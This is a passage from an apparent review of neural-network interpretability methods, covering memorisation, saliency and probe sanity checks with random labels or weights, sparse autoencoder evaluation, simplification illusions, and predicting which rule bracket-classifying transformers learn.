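This quantity is $2/T$ for $T$ examples spaced evenly around a circle. Computing it for the feature directions as well shows whether the network is storing examples or features.

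Memorisation therefore had a simple structure in these networks, but someone who looked only for features of the input would have missed it. To see the pentagon of examples, an interpreter has to run the training data through the network. An interpreter who has only the weights may find no clear structure and be unable to tell whether the network memorised its data or uses a rule that nobody has thought of.

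Real networks probably store both general features and individual examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main result, found that the networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. When one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored four general features and, in place of a fifth, that example. Henighan and colleagues expect their account to be too simple for real models.

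In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how a real language model recalls memorised facts. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and traced the recall to five layers that turn the parts of a name into a representation of the sport. These layers gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. The team ruled out some simple hypotheses but could not explain how the weights in those layers carry out the lookup, and judged that they had mostly failed in their more ambitious aim.

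Part of the difficulty is that arbitrary facts have no short explanation. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain $50{,}000\times\log_2 10$, or about 166,000, bits. Any explanation from which a reader could work out all the labels must be at least that long, whereas "return the first digit" explains the toy example in four words. An interpreter can still hope to explain how a network stores and retrieves its answers. *Computation in Superposition* made some progress on this with a small network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The trained network partly used the same mechanism as a network built by hand for the same task.

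An explanation that identifies only one mechanism may also be incomplete, even if it is correct. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how language models complete statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent mechanisms, each of which adds to the score of the correct answer.

### Interpretability methods on random labels and random weights

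A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that matter most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. Their first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. The second, inspired by Zhang and colleagues' experiment, retrains the network on randomly shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95 per cent. If a map looks the same after this retraining, it can't explain a relation between images and labels, because the retrained network never learned one.

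The simplest map, the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, changed substantially in both tests. So did the maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. They did change when the labels were random, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to someone inspecting them.

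Some saliency methods multiply the gradient by the input. In a picture of a digit on a background of zeros, the product is zero outside the digit, so the digit's shape appears in the saliency map whatever the network has learned. Randomising the network's weights changed the signs of the values in these maps but left the overall picture much the same. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake maps from a memorising network for legitimate explanations.

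A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results depend on the task. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. A method can therefore fail a randomisation test because the task makes the test hard to pass. If each picture contains a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector may both outline that object.

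In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) used memorising networks as controls for a different method, linear probing, which tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's outputs can predict some property of the input. They trained Inception networks on photographs of textures, with either true or entirely random labels, and probed an early layer for simple properties of colour and texture. These are the probes' mean squared errors on 376 images not used to fit them.

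| Property | Network trained on random labels | Network trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cyan | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Energy (a texture statistic) | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Amount of orange | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Correlation (a texture statistic) | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The memorising network gave the better result for two of the four properties, so a successful probe for colour is not evidence that a network has learned the real classes. Graziani and colleagues suggest that simple properties help a network memorise, though the early layers may just be passing on information about the image.

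On untrained networks, the probe's errors were 200,000 or more. The amount of cyan is a share of the pixels, so guessing the same share for every image would give an error below 1. The probe had probably become numerically unstable, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. Plain networks with six hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, gave a more useful result. As more labels were made random, the area of the digit became harder to read from deeper layers but stayed equally easy to read from the first. A probe can therefore pick up signs of memorisation if it covers several layers and there is a control to compare with.

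### Sparse autoencoders

Since 2023 many researchers have interpreted language models with sparse autoencoders. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The autoencoder is itself a small network. Its encoder computes the coefficients $z_j$, most of which are zero for any given input, and its decoder holds the directions $d_j$. A standard way to train it is to minimise

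$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training favours using few directions. Each $z_j$ is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, and often have a language model describe the texts on which it is active. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active, and its accuracy serves as an interpretability score.

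In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores and reconstruction quality were similar for the trained and random models. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, the interpretability scores fell close to chance.

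Random models can score well because they still respond consistently to each word. Many of their latents were active on one word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe accurately. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, such as those about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across words. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models and tended to stay low in random ones, so a better-chosen measure could distinguish the two kinds of model.

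Other evidence is more favourable to the usual interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work these scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and in their own results the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. Autoencoders also extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better when the underlying model was trained. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. A model with random weights has not fitted any data, so telling it from a trained model is easier than telling a learned rule from memorised answers.

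In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder at random values. A third let the decoder's directions move during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above. The best of these versions nearly matched ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

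The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and still satisfy the constraint. The stricter versions did worse on some measures. One type of autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variation in the model's activity when fully trained, but only 58 per cent with fixed directions and 60 per cent with a fixed encoder. Fixed directions still scored about 0.6 for editing facts, compared with about 0.73 for full training. Training the directions therefore matters, but an autoencoder can achieve much of its performance on the standard measures with directions it never learned.

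Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features to check whether autoencoders found them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, each of the four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. The best design recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. A feature that represents a single training example is about as rare as a feature can be, so an autoencoder would probably miss the features that reveal memorisation. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders themselves.

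### Explanations that hold only on familiar data

An explanation based on real structure in a trained network may still be wrong about inputs unlike those used to develop it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this for the common practice of simplifying a network's internal activity and interpreting the simplified version. They built the simplified networks and compared their predictions with those of the originals.

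Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified the network by keeping only the four main dimensions of the numbers that determine where the second layer attends. The simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost every time on bracket patterns seen in training. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect. Someone who used the simplified network to interpret the original would therefore have predicted failures that don't happen.

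Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, and would have led an interpreter to overestimate the original model's accuracy. It put all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring position. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

The gap also appeared in transformers trained to predict computer code. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to be an induction head, had the most effect when the model had to repeat an earlier word. In those cases, the simplified model agreed with the original 75 per cent of the time on Java, the language in the training data, and as little as 61 per cent of the time on other languages. But there was no visible gap on Java code with unusually deep nesting, so testing on unfamiliar data does not always reveal a bad simplification.

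*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers an explanation. Simplifying a network usually means keeping the directions in which its activity varies most, and features that are easy to compute tend to account for more of that variation. In one small network, the researchers could recover an easy feature perfectly from two directions, but they had to keep at least four to recover a harder feature better than chance. Simplification can therefore remove the harder feature, which may be the one that matters on new data.

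### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested explanations more directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asking whether looking inside a network while it processes familiar data can reveal which rule it will follow on new data. This is question 3, where training-time signals do worst.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. A network could learn to check only that the totals match, $o(n)=c(n)$, or it could also check that the brackets nest properly, which requires $o(j)\ge c(j)$ at every position. Every training string satisfied both conditions or neither, so both rules fitted the training data perfectly. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", where the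 totals match but the order is wrong.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separate the positions where $o(j)<c(j)$ from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But 32 per cent of those that followed the nesting rule had no such head.

They then compared several ways of predicting the rule for networks left out of the analysis. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, they left out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

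| Information used | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing how other networks with the same settings behaved would have predicted generalisation better than examining a network's internals. The internals became useful when the settings were new. But understanding the attention heads didn't make the forecasts more accurate, because general statistics that ignored nesting, such as the largest attention weight, worked just as well. Forecasts based on those statistics did have to be trained on networks whose behaviour on new strings was already known.

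Li and colleagues also looked for an early head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary in 79 transformers, which were trained like those of Qin and colleagues and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Their figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head mostly formed new questions by the grammatical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. In a task where the training losses were similar, the head therefore gives some indication, though far from a certain one, of which rule a network follows, using ordinary data alone.

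### The case for looking inside

These results support a reply to the sceptical argument. If a good fit and a smooth loss curve do not show which rule a network has learned, examining the network becomes more important. A precise description of its mechanism also lets people predict its outputs on inputs that nobody has tried. In Amir's two-weight model, for example, anyone who reads the weights as "three times the first input plus four times the second" can calculate the model's answer to any input. No training-time signal could forecast in general how accurate those answers will be, and someone who has read the weights still needs to know the right answers to judge them.

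For a model that small, running it on the inputs would do just as well. An explanation is more valuable when there are too many possible inputs to test, and the method that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found for modular addition shows that a trained network can have an explanation that covers every case. Inspecting a network can also reveal more than its test score does, as it did for the networks whose inner layers still separated the true classes after their outputs had fitted wrong labels. Li and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns in a larger model to work out a specific way to make it fail, then confirmed their explanation by producing the failure.

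The reply is strongest where researchers have found such a mechanism, and so far they have found complete ones mainly in small networks trained on simple tasks. It does not support weaker claims, such as that a network must understand a concept because a probe or a latent can detect it.

Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers behind the bracket experiments, argues that interpretability researchers should also study how a network's mechanisms form during training. Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) criticises the practice of studying only the finished model, and compares it to doing biology while ignoring evolution. Without the training history, Saphra writes, it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting a famous line about evolution.

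As one example, Saphra asks whether language models build sentences from phrases. A finished model's activity might suggest that they do, but the same activity could arise because some words often occur together. *Interpretability Creationism* cites further evidence from training that models first learn relations between nearby words, then learn longer ones more easily if these build on familiar phrases. Checkpoints saved during training can also help to show whether two groups of finished networks learned different rules or one group is just at an earlier stage of the same process.

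The bracket networks show behaviour that is hard to explain from the finished network alone. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Many other one-layer networks seemed to use it on new strings for part of their training. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar data but not elsewhere.

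Saphra proposes following a particular mechanism through training, whereas the signals in earlier sections reduce the run to one number and use it to predict test error. The evidence against time to fit as a predictor therefore doesn't count against this proposal. But it requires saved checkpoints, which many developers don't publish, and an account of how a mechanism developed can be appealing but wrong if nobody tests its predictions.

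### Checks for a claimed mechanism

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour on new inputs. In its example, a translation system might represent gender directly or infer it from a person's profession. Both explanations of how the system handles gender are reproducible, so deciding which one to act on requires testing the system on inputs where they predict different behaviour.

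The experiments on random labels are a reason to start with a memorising control, which means applying the same interpretation method to a matched network trained on random labels. If the supposed sign of a rule is just as strong in the control, it is not evidence of a rule. An untrained network takes less compute to use as a control, but it shows only whether the result depends on training at all. For large language models it may be the only practical option, since a memorising control would need another pretraining run. The task also has to be one where a correct explanation would differ between the original network and the control, as the reply to Adebayo and colleagues showed.

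The next check is to write down a prediction of how the network will behave on inputs outside the training data, using inputs on which rival explanations disagree, and then test it. A thousand such inputs may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests, because if the network follows one rule throughout, a lucky guess about that rule gets them all right. Testing several kinds of input helps, and so does repeating the prediction on networks trained from other random seeds, as Li and colleagues did.

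Finally, the interpreter should change the supposed mechanism and see whether the output changes as expected, because a sign that predicts a rule need not be part of the mechanism that carries it out. In the bracket networks, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one type of nesting head then followed the nesting rule less often, which suggests that those heads supported it. Networks with another type followed it more often, so those heads had interfered with it, even though both types predicted the rule about equally well.

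The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Other parts of a network may compensate for a lost mechanism on familiar data but not on other data. Researchers should therefore intervene on unfamiliar inputs too, and compare the effect with that of similar changes to random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues achieved much of their success in editing facts with random directions alone.
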